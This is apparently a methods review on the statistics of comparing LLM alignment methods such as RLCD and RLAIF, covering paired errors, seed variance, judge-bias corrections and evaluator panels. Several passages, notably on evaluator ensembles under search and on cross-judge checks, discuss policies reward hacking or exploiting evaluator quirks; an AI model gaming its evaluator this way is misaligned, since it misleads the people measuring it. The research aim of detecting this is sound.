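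The same formula implies that a study needs about (2.8 × s/Δ)² prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of size Δ. Detecting a gap of 0.11 takes roughly 1,500 prompts if s is 1.5 and 4,100 if s is 2.5. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested a similar calculation on three pairs of real models whose accuracy differed by 6 to 10 percentage points. With the calculated number of prompts, the test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of trials, against a target of 80%.

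More prompts are not the only way to gain precision. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation between questions from the variation between a model's answers to one question. If each method writes k answers to every prompt and the researchers average their scores, then

standard error² = (variance between prompts + variance between answers / k) / n

Suppose s is 1.5, so the total variance is 2.25, and that 0.75 of this comes from prompts and 1.5 from answers. Sampling five answers per prompt would reduce the standard error from 0.047 to 0.032. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that answers usually contributed more variance than prompts. On a set of 164 programming problems, two models must typically differ by 11 percentage points to pass an unpaired significance test and by 8 to pass a paired one. Pairing and averaging over many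 answers together lower the required difference to between 2 and 4 points. Most of these benchmarks mark answers right or wrong, so the split between prompt and answer variance could be different for reward scores.

These formulas all assume independent prompts. If several prompts come from the same conversation, their gaps will tend to be similar and s/√n will be too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the clustered standard error. With groups of five prompts and a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the correct standard error is almost 50% larger than s/√n.

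Adding prompts also doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of evaluator. The paired standard error shows how precisely a study measured one evaluator's preferences, including its mistaken ones. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimates that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications because they ignored choices such as the judge and the wording of its prompt.

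### Training the same method again

The formulas so far treat the two policies as fixed, but a second run of either method could produce a better or worse policy.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, spent weeks trying to improve a model's reasoning in Greek before they found how much scores vary between training runs. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the data and some starting parameters, and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data and training recipe they had been interpreting, while the test's sampling error was only about 3.4 points. They estimated that reliably detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each configuration.

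Reinforcement learning results can vary just as much between runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained policies with two rewards, three times each, and measured how much their behaviour depended on their stated reasoning. The results were 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 for one reward and 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 for the other. All six results were statistically significant on their own, but a study with one run per reward could have found either reward ahead.

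Other methods vary much less between seeds. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the standard deviations were 0.3 to 0.5 points, while the new method led the ordinary one by about 4 points. Researchers therefore need to measure the variation for their own method.

If the scores of separately trained policies vary with standard deviation τ and each method has k runs, the comparison of the two methods has

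standard error² ≈ s²/n + 2τ²/k

Suppose τ is 0.1 and s is 1.5. When two methods are close, this τ corresponds to a variation of about 2.7 points in win rate, similar to what Lin and colleagues saw between their runs. With one run per method and 1,000 prompts, it raises the standard error from 0.047 to 0.149.

| RLCD's gap to RLAIF | Standard errors from zero, these two policies | Standard errors from zero, the methods in general |
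|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 19.4 | 6.2 |
| 0.32 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.30 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| −0.11 | −2.3 | −0.7 |

The first column is relevant to choosing between two finished policies, and the second to choosing a method for training a new one. RLCD's lead on helpfulness with 7B data is convincing for either purpose. Its leads on harmlessness are convincing for these particular policies, but as evidence about the methods they only just pass the usual threshold under this assumption.

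### How many comparisons a study makes

The held-out scores allow 12 comparisons between RLCD and another policy, three in each setting. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 2.9 standard errors. RLCD's loss on helpfulness would then not be significant even if s were 1.5.

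Comparisons that share prompts and policies aren't independent, so this correction is stricter than necessary. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents software that instead widens all the intervals jointly and shows which methods are statistically tied.

A count of wins is also weak evidence about which method is better. Suppose RLAIF, context distillation and RLCD were equally good, so that each had a one-in-three chance of coming first in any setting. One of them would still come first in at least three of four settings a third of the time. A method that was better everywhere, with an 80% chance of winning each setting, would win all four only 41% of the time. Three wins and a loss could therefore occur in either case. The sizes of the gaps and their standard errors distinguish these cases much better than the count does.

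### Different kinds of prompts

Some differences between sets of prompts are real. The clearest evidence comes from *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They used up to 1.5 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, to train a model that predicts how 130 language models would rank on a given prompt. On about 41,500 new votes, one average ranking for every prompt predicted the votes somewhat better than guessing. Using the predicted ranking for each prompt added a further improvement several times as large.

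An average can hide a model's performance on rare kinds of prompts. Database queries make up only 0.6% of the prompts on the site, so a model could answer them very badly and still rank about the same. In a similar analysis, *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) describes a model that won 95% of its comparisons on algebra questions, which were too rare to raise its overall rank much.

The models in these studies come from many developers, so they probably differ more by topic than two policies trained from the same base. But the source of the AI feedback alone can produce such differences. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preference pairs chosen by several evaluators, including a new method that scores answers against a checklist written for each instruction. The table compares results on IFEval, which tests requirements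 that a program can check, such as using a certain number of commas, and InFoBench, which tests more open-ended requirements.

| Source of the feedback | IFEval, strict, whole prompt | InFoBench, overall |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 83.5 |
| Judge with four fixed criteria | 69.1 | 80.0 |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 |
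| Checklists | 72.6 | 84.1 |

Both reward models improved the policy on InFoBench and made it worse on IFEval. The Skywork model's policy gained 6.4 points on InFoBench's hard questions but lost 1.7 on the easy ones. The Skywork policy also beat the checklist policy by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests. A researcher could make either kind of feedback look better by choosing the benchmark. The checklist policy was the only one to improve on all five benchmarks, although its gain on the IFEval measure above was only 0.1.

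If a method's lead differs between sets of prompts, the overall result depends on how many of each kind the test includes. With 30B data, GPT-4 preferred RLCD to RLAIF on 60.3% of harmlessness prompts, 47.8% of helpfulness prompts and 35.9% of story outlines. If the three sets were weighted equally, RLCD's overall win rate would be 48%. If 80% of the prompts were about harmlessness and the rest were split evenly, it would be 57%. Neither mix is correct in general, so it is better to report each set separately and, if a single number is needed, to weight the sets by expected use.

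Even when two policies tie on one set of prompts, they can behave differently. Lee and colleagues compared policies trained on AI and human feedback, and people preferred each policy's summaries 50% of the time. The researchers noticed that the policy trained on human feedback sometimes invented plausible details, such as an author's age. The policy trained on AI feedback sometimes wrote run-on sentences or ended with "How do I get over this?" when that question wasn't in the original post. Someone summarising medical notes would mind the invented details much more than the clumsy sentences.

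This is still only an observation from reading examples. In a blind test on 70 posts, people ranked the summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and the differences weren't significant. But a test that small could easily miss a fault that appears in only a few summaries.

The two methods also didn't tie on every task. On helpfulness, people preferred the policy trained on AI feedback to the one trained on human feedback 52% of the time, which again wasn't a significant difference. On harmlessness, they rated 88% of the AI-feedback policy's replies harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback policy.

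### Why a larger labelling model helps RLAIF catch up

RLCD's lead over RLAIF on helpfulness disappears when LLaMA-30B produces the training data. Yang and colleagues' simplified model of label noise suggests why. In this model, every answer has a true quality. Answers to the same prompt vary around an average with standard deviation q. RLAIF's labeller perceives each answer's quality with an error, whose standard deviation is e, and prefers the answer that seems better. The probability of a correct label is then

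RLAIF: 1/2 + arctan(q/e)/π

RLCD has no labeller. Its positive prompt produces answers that are better by δ on average, and its label is correct whenever the answer to the positive prompt really is better:

RLCD: Φ(δ / (q√2))

With q fixed at 1, the formulas give these results.

| Labeller's error (e) | RLAIF labels correct | RLCD labels correct, δ = 1 | RLCD labels correct, δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
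| 2 | 65% | 76% | 92% |
| 1 | 75% | 76% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 76% | 92% |

A better labeller improves RLAIF's labels and leaves RLCD's unchanged. If the contrast between RLCD's prompts is modest, RLAIF can overtake it.

Close pairs are hard for both methods. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, when two answers differed in quality by at most 0.2, RLAIF's labels were correct 52.8% of the time with q and e both at 1, and RLCD's were correct 57.4% of the time with δ at 3. However, a strong contrast between RLCD's prompts produces few such pairs, and most of the others may be too easy for the reward model to learn much from. The researchers therefore suggest weakening the contrast for larger models, but they used the same prompts for both sizes, so RLCD with 30B data may not have been at its best.

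RLAIF won't necessarily catch up under this model. A larger language model may also write answers of more even quality, which lowers q. If q and e fall in the same proportion, RLAIF's accuracy stays the same and RLCD's rises. The explanation works only if labelling errors shrink proportionally faster than the differences between answers.

The label accuracies on helpfulness, as judged by the held-out model, fit this condition. RLAIF's accuracy rose from 56% with LLaMA-7B to 66% with LLaMA-30B, and RLCD's rose from 68% to 74%. From these figures, the formulas give a labeller's error that fell from about 5.2 times q to 1.8 times q and a δ that rose from about 0.7 to 0.9 times q. The formulas fail on harmlessness because RLAIF's accuracy was below 50%, and purely random errors can't push it that low.

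The same held-out model produced both these accuracies and RLCD's higher held-out scores, so the accuracies are not independent support for the scores. Any errors the model shares with RLCD's labels would raise both figures, and its other errors mean the fitted values are only rough.

Measuring the accuracy of the two methods' reward models on human-labelled pairs does not require the held-out model, although the pairs come from the same dataset as that model's training labels. On helpfulness, RLCD's reward model was 3.8 percentage points more accurate than RLAIF's with 7B data, but only 0.5 points more accurate with 30B data. These gaps match the policies' results better than the label accuracies do, since RLCD's labels were still 8 points more accurate with 30B data.

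### Keeping the answers and changing the labels

Yang and colleagues trained another version of RLCD to separate the effect of RLCD's answers from the effect of its labels. This version kept the answers to the positive and negative prompts, but the language model labeled them using RLAIF's instructions. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred ordinary RLCD to this rescored version, alongside ordinary RLCD's win rates against RLAIF.

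| Task and question | Against rescored RLCD, 7B | Against RLAIF, 7B | Against rescored RLCD, 30B | Against RLAIF, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness prompts, more harmless | 86.0% | 84.8% | 54.6% | 60.3% |
| Harmlessness prompts, more helpful | 75.8% | 71.0% | 53.2% | 55.3% |
| Helpfulness prompts | 86.3% | 85.4% | 47.3% | 47.8% |
| Story outlines | 88.8% | 78.5% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

Changing only the labels had almost the same effect as switching to RLAIF. With LLaMA-7B, RLCD's contrasting answers were of little use when the model had to label them itself. With LLaMA-30B, the model's own labels worked about as well as the automatic ones on harmlessness and helpfulness, and better on outlines. This is the best evidence that the labeller's ability explains most of the change in RLCD's lead. It relies on GPT-4 rather than the held-out model, but people slightly preferred RLCD to RLAIF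 on outlines with 30B data.

Later experiments show that more accurate automatic labels aren't always enough to keep RLCD ahead. Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o to check how often an answer to a positive helpfulness prompt was worse than an answer to the plain prompt. This happened 15.4% of the time with a 2B model, 8.8% with an 8B model and 3.4% with a 32B model, so larger models follow such prompts more reliably. But the more careful version of RLAIF, with a 70B labeller, beat RLCD in most comparisons, and on summaries it led by 3 to 4 points with all three models. Lin and colleagues conclude that easy, cleanly labelled pairs have limits as training data. Their own method, which starts with such pairs and adds harder ones later, beat both RLCD and this version of RLAIF.

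The size of the labeller doesn't always matter as much as it did in the RLCD study. When Lee and colleagues replaced their largest labeller with one the same size as the policy, agreement with human labels on summaries fell from 78.0% to 62.7%. People still preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 68% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from the 71% for the policy trained with the largest labeller. LLaMA-7B's labels were much closer to chance, which left more room for a larger labeller to help.

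### When the gain comes from a stronger model

A larger labelling model also makes it harder to tell how much of a gain comes from the training method. Sharma and colleagues studied a common recipe in which a "teacher" model writes answers for the policy to imitate and a "critic" model then provides AI feedback. Developers often used GPT-3.5 as the teacher and the stronger GPT-4 as the critic. With this combination, AI feedback raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points for most base models.

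Sharma and colleagues then had GPT-4 write the answers to be imitated too. Policies that only imitated GPT-4 did as well as or better than those that imitated GPT-3.5 and then learned from GPT-4's feedback. Training the GPT-4 imitators on GPT-4's feedback as well helped little or not at all. The pattern was the same when Claude was both teacher and critic. Most of the apparent benefit of AI feedback had come from using a critic stronger than the teacher. The critic was also the evaluator in these tests, which should have favoured the policies trained on its feedback.

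The results also depended on the base model. After AI feedback, Mistral 7B won about 70% of its comparisons with an older OpenAI model, while Llama 7B won about 46%. Swapping the answers used for feedback between the two models changed each result by less than 3 points. So a method's gain on one base model may be a poor guide to its gain on another.

In the RLCD study, LLaMA-30B could likewise have improved RLAIF's policy simply by being a better model than the 7B policy. Context distillation partly tests this, because it trains the policy to imitate LLaMA-30B's answers. It scored −0.28 on helpfulness, far below RLAIF's 0.91, so imitating those answers can't account for RLAIF's gain. But LLaMA-30B was not trained as an assistant and often gave short answers to the positive prompt, which made it a much weaker teacher than GPT-4. Yang and colleagues did not test imitation of a strong assistant's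 answers, and Sharma and colleagues' results suggest it could have been hard to beat.

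## Checking the evaluator and using more than one

Researchers can find out how far to trust an evaluator by asking people to judge some of the same outputs. They show people both methods' answers to a random sample of the test prompts, without saying which method wrote which, and compare people's choices with the evaluator's. The answers have to come from the methods being compared, because an evaluator that agreed with people on older answers may agree with them less on answers from a trained policy.

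### Agreement for each method's wins

Suppose people judge 200 prompts and each method wins half of them.

| | Evaluator picks A | Evaluator picks B |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer A (100 prompts) | 80 | 20 |
| People prefer B (100 prompts) | 40 | 60 |

The evaluator agrees with people on 140 of the 200 prompts (70%), but it gives A 120 wins (60%) when people were evenly split. This is because, as the two rows show, it is right 80% of the time when A is better (q1) and only 60% of the time when B is better (q0).

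Yang and colleagues published only GPT-4's overall agreement with people, which is too little to tell how often people preferred RLCD. On harmlessness with 7B data, GPT-4 preferred RLCD to RLAIF 84.8% of the time and agreed with people on 76.1% of pairs. If both figures applied to the same pairs, people could have preferred RLCD on anywhere from 61% to 91% of them. GPT-4 would also have picked RLCD on more than half of the pairs where people preferred RLAIF, because RLCD's win rate is higher than the agreement rate. These results are approximate because the two figures come from different numbers of prompts.

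### Correcting the win rate

Let θ be the share of prompts on which A is really better and p the share on which the evaluator picks A. The evaluator can pick A correctly, which happens on θq1 of the prompts, or by mistake, which happens on (1 − θ)(1 − q0). So

p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0) = θ(q0 + q1 − 1) + 1 − q0

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) applied it to LLM judges. The formula also applies to a reward model if we count the higher-scoring answer as its choice.

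| Observed win rate for A | q1 | q0 | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 70% |
| 60% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 80% |

When the evaluator is equally accurate for both methods, its errors pull the win rate towards 50% but don't change the winner. Unequal accuracy is more dangerous because it can produce a winner when the methods are tied. In a tie, the measured win rate for A will be 50% + (q1 − q0)/2, where q1 is the evaluator's accuracy when A's response is better and q0 is its accuracy when B's is better. Accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6 would therefore turn a tie into a 60% to 40% win for A.

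*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula works only if the evaluator does better than guessing. If the evaluator guesses at random, the denominator, q0 + q1 − 1, is zero, and no correction can recover the win rate from its judgments.

Even with the same judge, the correction changes some results more than others. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. It correctly classified 87.1% of matching criticisms and 96.8% of non-matching ones. Correcting for these error rates lowers a raw match rate of 6%, typical of reviewer pairs that included a human, to about 3%. The raw rate for pairs of AI reviewers was around 20%, and the correction changes it by less than a percentage point because missed matches and false matches nearly cancel at that level.

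### How the correction widens the error bars

The true values of q1 and q0 are unknown, and estimates from a few hundred labels are rough. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the variance of the corrected win rate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

Here n is the number of prompts that only the evaluator judged, and m1 and m0 are the numbers of human-labelled prompts that A and B won, respectively. The first term is the usual sampling error, and the other two come from estimating q0 and q1. Dividing by (q0 + q1 − 1)² increases all three terms. If both rates are 0.75, this division multiplies the variance by four.

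Suppose the evaluator judges 1,000 prompts, and people and the evaluator both judge another 200. In the table, q1 and q0 are both 0.75 and the true win rate is 70%.

| Estimate | Expected result | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator alone, uncorrected | 60% | ±3.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 70% | ±13.5 points |
| The 200 human labels alone | 70% | ±6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered estimate | 70% | ±5.7 points |

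Although the uncorrected evaluator estimate is the most precise, it is biased. Correcting it removes the bias, but the result is only half as precise as averaging the 200 human labels alone.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human labels alone, assuming the evaluator can judge unlimited prompts. If q1 and q0 are equal, both must be at least about 0.85, and even then the correction helps only when the true win rate is near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task. The correction still removed most of the bias in six models' Chatbot Arena win rates, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

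The last row of the table uses *prediction-powered inference*, which starts from the human labels:

estimate = human win rate + λ × (evaluator's win rate on the other prompts − evaluator's win rate on the labelled prompts)

If the labelled prompts happened to favour A, the evaluator's win rate will probably be higher on them too, and the second term corrects for this. The weight λ is close to zero for a poor evaluator, so the estimate then relies almost entirely on the human labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites simulations from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) in which this method was more precise than Rogan–Gladen, especially when the evaluator was weak.

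The corrected estimates can still be only slightly more precise than estimates from human labels alone. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared LLM judges with workers' ratings of AI output in their own occupations. With λ fixed at 1, the corrected estimates had up to 1.8 times the standard deviation of the human-only ones. With a tuned λ, the ratio was between 0.96 and 1.02, so using the judges' scores barely changed the precision. Very small samples are also a problem. The software in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* requires at least 15 human labels before it reports LLM-judge statistics.

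A few hundred human labels are often more useful as a separate result than for correcting thousands of automatic verdicts. Researchers still need them to check whether the evaluator favours one method.

### Error rates do not transfer between methods

Measuring an evaluator's error rates once and reusing them saves on human labels, which are expensive. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid when the true win rate changes, provided that q1 and q0 stay the same. Fiedler tested what happens when q1 and q0 change.

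In Fiedler's experiment, two judges marked exam answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as right or wrong. An answer key gave the models' true accuracy. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points.

| Subject and judge | True lead | Uncorrected | Corrected, shared error rates | Prediction-powered, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | 14.9 |
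| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | 13.7 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

Sharing the error rates across models made every result worse than no correction, and all four 95% intervals excluded zero. In biology, both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, q0 + q1 − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Labelling each model's answers separately identified the right winner but overstated its lead.

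The maths results are more worrying, because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly between the two models. So when two models are close, finding no significant difference isn't enough to justify using the same error rates for both. In a comparison like RLCD's, the rates measured for RLCD against RLAIF shouldn't be reused for RLCD against context distillation, or for the same methods with data from a larger model.

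### Averaging several evaluators

Another approach is to average the scores of several evaluators. Suppose there are k of them on a common scale, each with error variance v, and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error adds up k variances and k(k − 1) covariances and divides by k²:

[kv + k(k − 1)ρv] / k² = v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

| Evaluators (k) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
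|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00v | 1.00v | 1.00v |
| 3 | 0.33v | 0.47v | 0.67v |
| 10 | 0.10v | 0.28v | 0.55v |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.20v | 0.50v |

When ρ is 0.5, using ten judges instead of the three in Mahmoud and colleagues' panel removes little more error. The formula also leaves out any constant bias that the judges share, which averaging doesn't remove.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, cite a result in which a panel of nine leading models from seven families was equivalent to about two independent votes. In one of their own tests, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent votes. The true figure may be higher, because they measured errors against another reward model, and any noise in that reference looks like an error that all four share.

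Measuring disagreement within a panel doesn't detect errors that the judges share. If four judges all give an answer 8 out of 10, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all four judges may have overrated it. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't distinguish these cases. The spread between judges measures only the errors that averaging already reduces, so a panel can be unanimous and badly wrong, as some of the judges in Liu and colleagues' experiments were.

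### A guarantee for panels under search

Afrin and Shihab also ask how far a panel can be fooled when someone searches for answers it likes. They analyse best-of-n sampling in which the panel's average score picks one of K answers to a prompt. On average, the panel overstates that answer's quality by at most

b + √(2v log K)

where b is the panel's constant bias on that prompt and v now describes the error of the panel's average. The selected answer is worse than the best of the K by at most 2√(2v log K) on average. The bias drops out here because it affects all K answers equally.

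Suppose each judge's error variance is 1 and b is 0. With 16 answers, the limit on the overstatement is 2.35 for one judge and 1.86 for four judges with ρ at 0.5. With 256 answers, the limit for the four judges rises to 2.63, so the larger search more than cancels the benefit of the three extra judges.

The guarantee holds only if the judges' scores are on a common scale and very large errors are no more likely than under a normal curve with variance v. If the search uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, this limit on errors must still hold after every step. Reinforcement learning is likely to break it, because training keeps moving the policy towards the evaluator's mistakes. Afrin and Shihab say that their result doesn't cover such training in general.

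The guarantee was also hard to use. They derived a version that estimates v from data and tried it on school maths problems, but every limit was as wide as the scoring scale. They estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs of answers, rather than the 80 they used.

Their other results on the same problems are more encouraging. A very small model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and panels of up to five reward models chose among them. The five-model panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single reward models on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Its scores also overstated the quality of the chosen answers less. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not clearly beat a plain average. The small model solved only 3% of the problems, so these results may not carry over to stronger models.

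The study's training pilot tested whether prompts the judges disagree on make better training data. Afrin and Shihab trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation on either those prompts or a random selection, and used the panel's average to label both sets. On a held-out judge, the policy trained on the disputed prompts scored higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 in three runs. The average lead was 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069. This is too little data to show a benefit or rule one out, and the pilot did not test whether a panel prevents reward hacking.

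### Scoring the same answers with a second evaluator

Scoring separately with a second evaluator shows whether a result depends on the first. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much three public reward models disagree. For each of 300 prompts, a Qwen3 model wrote ten answers, and each reward model ranked them. The measure of disagreement was the Kendall tau distance, which is how many of the 45 pairs of answers two rankings put in opposite orders.

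| | UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen | UltraRM and Skywork-Llama | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall tau distance | 18.13 | 13.95 | 22.5 |
| Pairs in opposite orders | 40.3% | 31.0% | 50% |
| Same top answer | 19.7% | 35.7% | 10% |

UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen disagree on 40.3% of the pairs. If one answer in each pair is better, one of the models must be wrong whenever they disagree. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 40.3%, and at least one model is wrong on more than 20% of the pairs. High agreement would not show that the error rates are low, because both models can be wrong about the same pair.

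Two evaluators can score single answers this differently and still rank methods the same way. Wang and colleagues' method adjusts the rewards that steer a model as it generates text. With Skywork-Qwen supplying those rewards, the method scored higher than the ordinary version by 0.10 on Skywork-Qwen's scale and by 0.06 on UltraRM's. The two scales have different units, so we can't tell whether the lead shrank under UltraRM.

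Many researchers now use different judges for training and evaluation. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B as the judge for training and GPT-4.1-mini for evaluation, and checked GPT-4.1-mini's scores against those of three human annotators.

In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a method called T²-GRPO to train a Qwen model to talk with simulated dementia patients, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. In the main evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 gave T²-GRPO 0.82 for quality of care and the next best method 0.74. To check whether the policy had merely learned to score well with Qwen judges, they had DeepSeek-V3.2 and the training judge score 2,000 of its conversations. The rank correlation between the two judges' total rewards was 0.91, and they disagreed about safety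 in only 47 conversations.

Song and colleagues conclude that the policy is unlikely to be exploiting quirks of the Qwen family. The check supports this only partly, because every conversation came from the final T²-GRPO policy. If that policy had a habit that both judges overrate, they would still agree. The check also doesn't show whether DeepSeek would score T²-GRPO above the other methods, because it didn't include their conversations.

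Their human evaluation is more relevant to comparing methods. Three people judged each of 400 pairs of responses, one from T²-GRPO and one from another method. Claude's scores implied the same preference as the majority on 81.3% of pairs. Most of the 75 mismatches were pairs that people had called a tie, and Claude's scores and the majority favoured opposite responses in only 24. Song and colleagues don't give separate agreement rates for the pairs T²-GRPO won and the pairs it lost, so the overall rate could still hide a bias for or against T²-GRPO.

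### When the human labels are noisy

All of these corrections treat the human label as correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume that people don't disagree, or that some agreed procedure has settled their disagreements. In Song and colleagues' study, the human raters agreed only moderately, with a chance-corrected score of 0.52.

Suppose A is better on 70% of prompts and human labelers randomly pick the worse response 20% of the time. A then wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the human labels. The corrected estimate will be about 62%, no matter how many labels the researchers collect. Even if the evaluator were perfect, the correction would lower its accurate estimate of 70% to about 62%.

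Random mistakes like these shrink the lead but don't reverse it. Researchers can estimate how common they are by having several people judge each pair, and a majority vote reduces them. But if people systematically prefer longer or more confident answers, the majority will too, and the correction will preserve their bias. An evaluator with the same bias will appear more accurate than it is. Finding these errors requires a more reliable check, such as experts with time to research the facts or tasks whose answers a program can verify.

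Some disagreement comes from people wanting different things from an answer, rather than from error. Correcting the evaluator can't make a win rate apply to people unlike the raters.

### What a comparison should report

Fiedler recommends that studies using LLM judges report q1, q0 and their intervals, say whether the compared models share error rates, and make weaker claims when these figures are poor. Studies comparing training methods need to report more than this.

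| Item to report | Error it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Who labelled the evaluator's training data, and the exact question they answered | The evaluator and the training signal reward different things |
| Base models, labels and training text that the evaluator shares with each method | Shared errors that favour one method |
| Agreement with people on these outputs, separately for each method's wins | An evaluator that turns a tie into a win |
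| Raw and corrected win rates, with intervals | A lead that disappears after correction |
| Average gap, spread of gaps and win rate on the same prompts | A few extreme scores that decide the average |
| Prompts left out, and why | Averages over different sets of prompts |
| Paired standard errors and results from repeated training runs | A lead due to the choice of prompts or a lucky run |
| Answer lengths and a length-adjusted result | A preference for length that looks like quality |
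| Scores during training, and how the researchers chose when to stop | Overoptimisation, or tuning on the evaluator |
| A second evaluator's scores for every method | A ranking that depends on one evaluator |
| Agreement between the human raters | Noise in the labels used to check the evaluator |

Some of these items require almost no extra work. Yang and colleagues already had 200 human comparisons for each pair of methods. They could have reported the agreement for each method's wins, for both GPT-4 and the held-out reward model, without collecting new labels.
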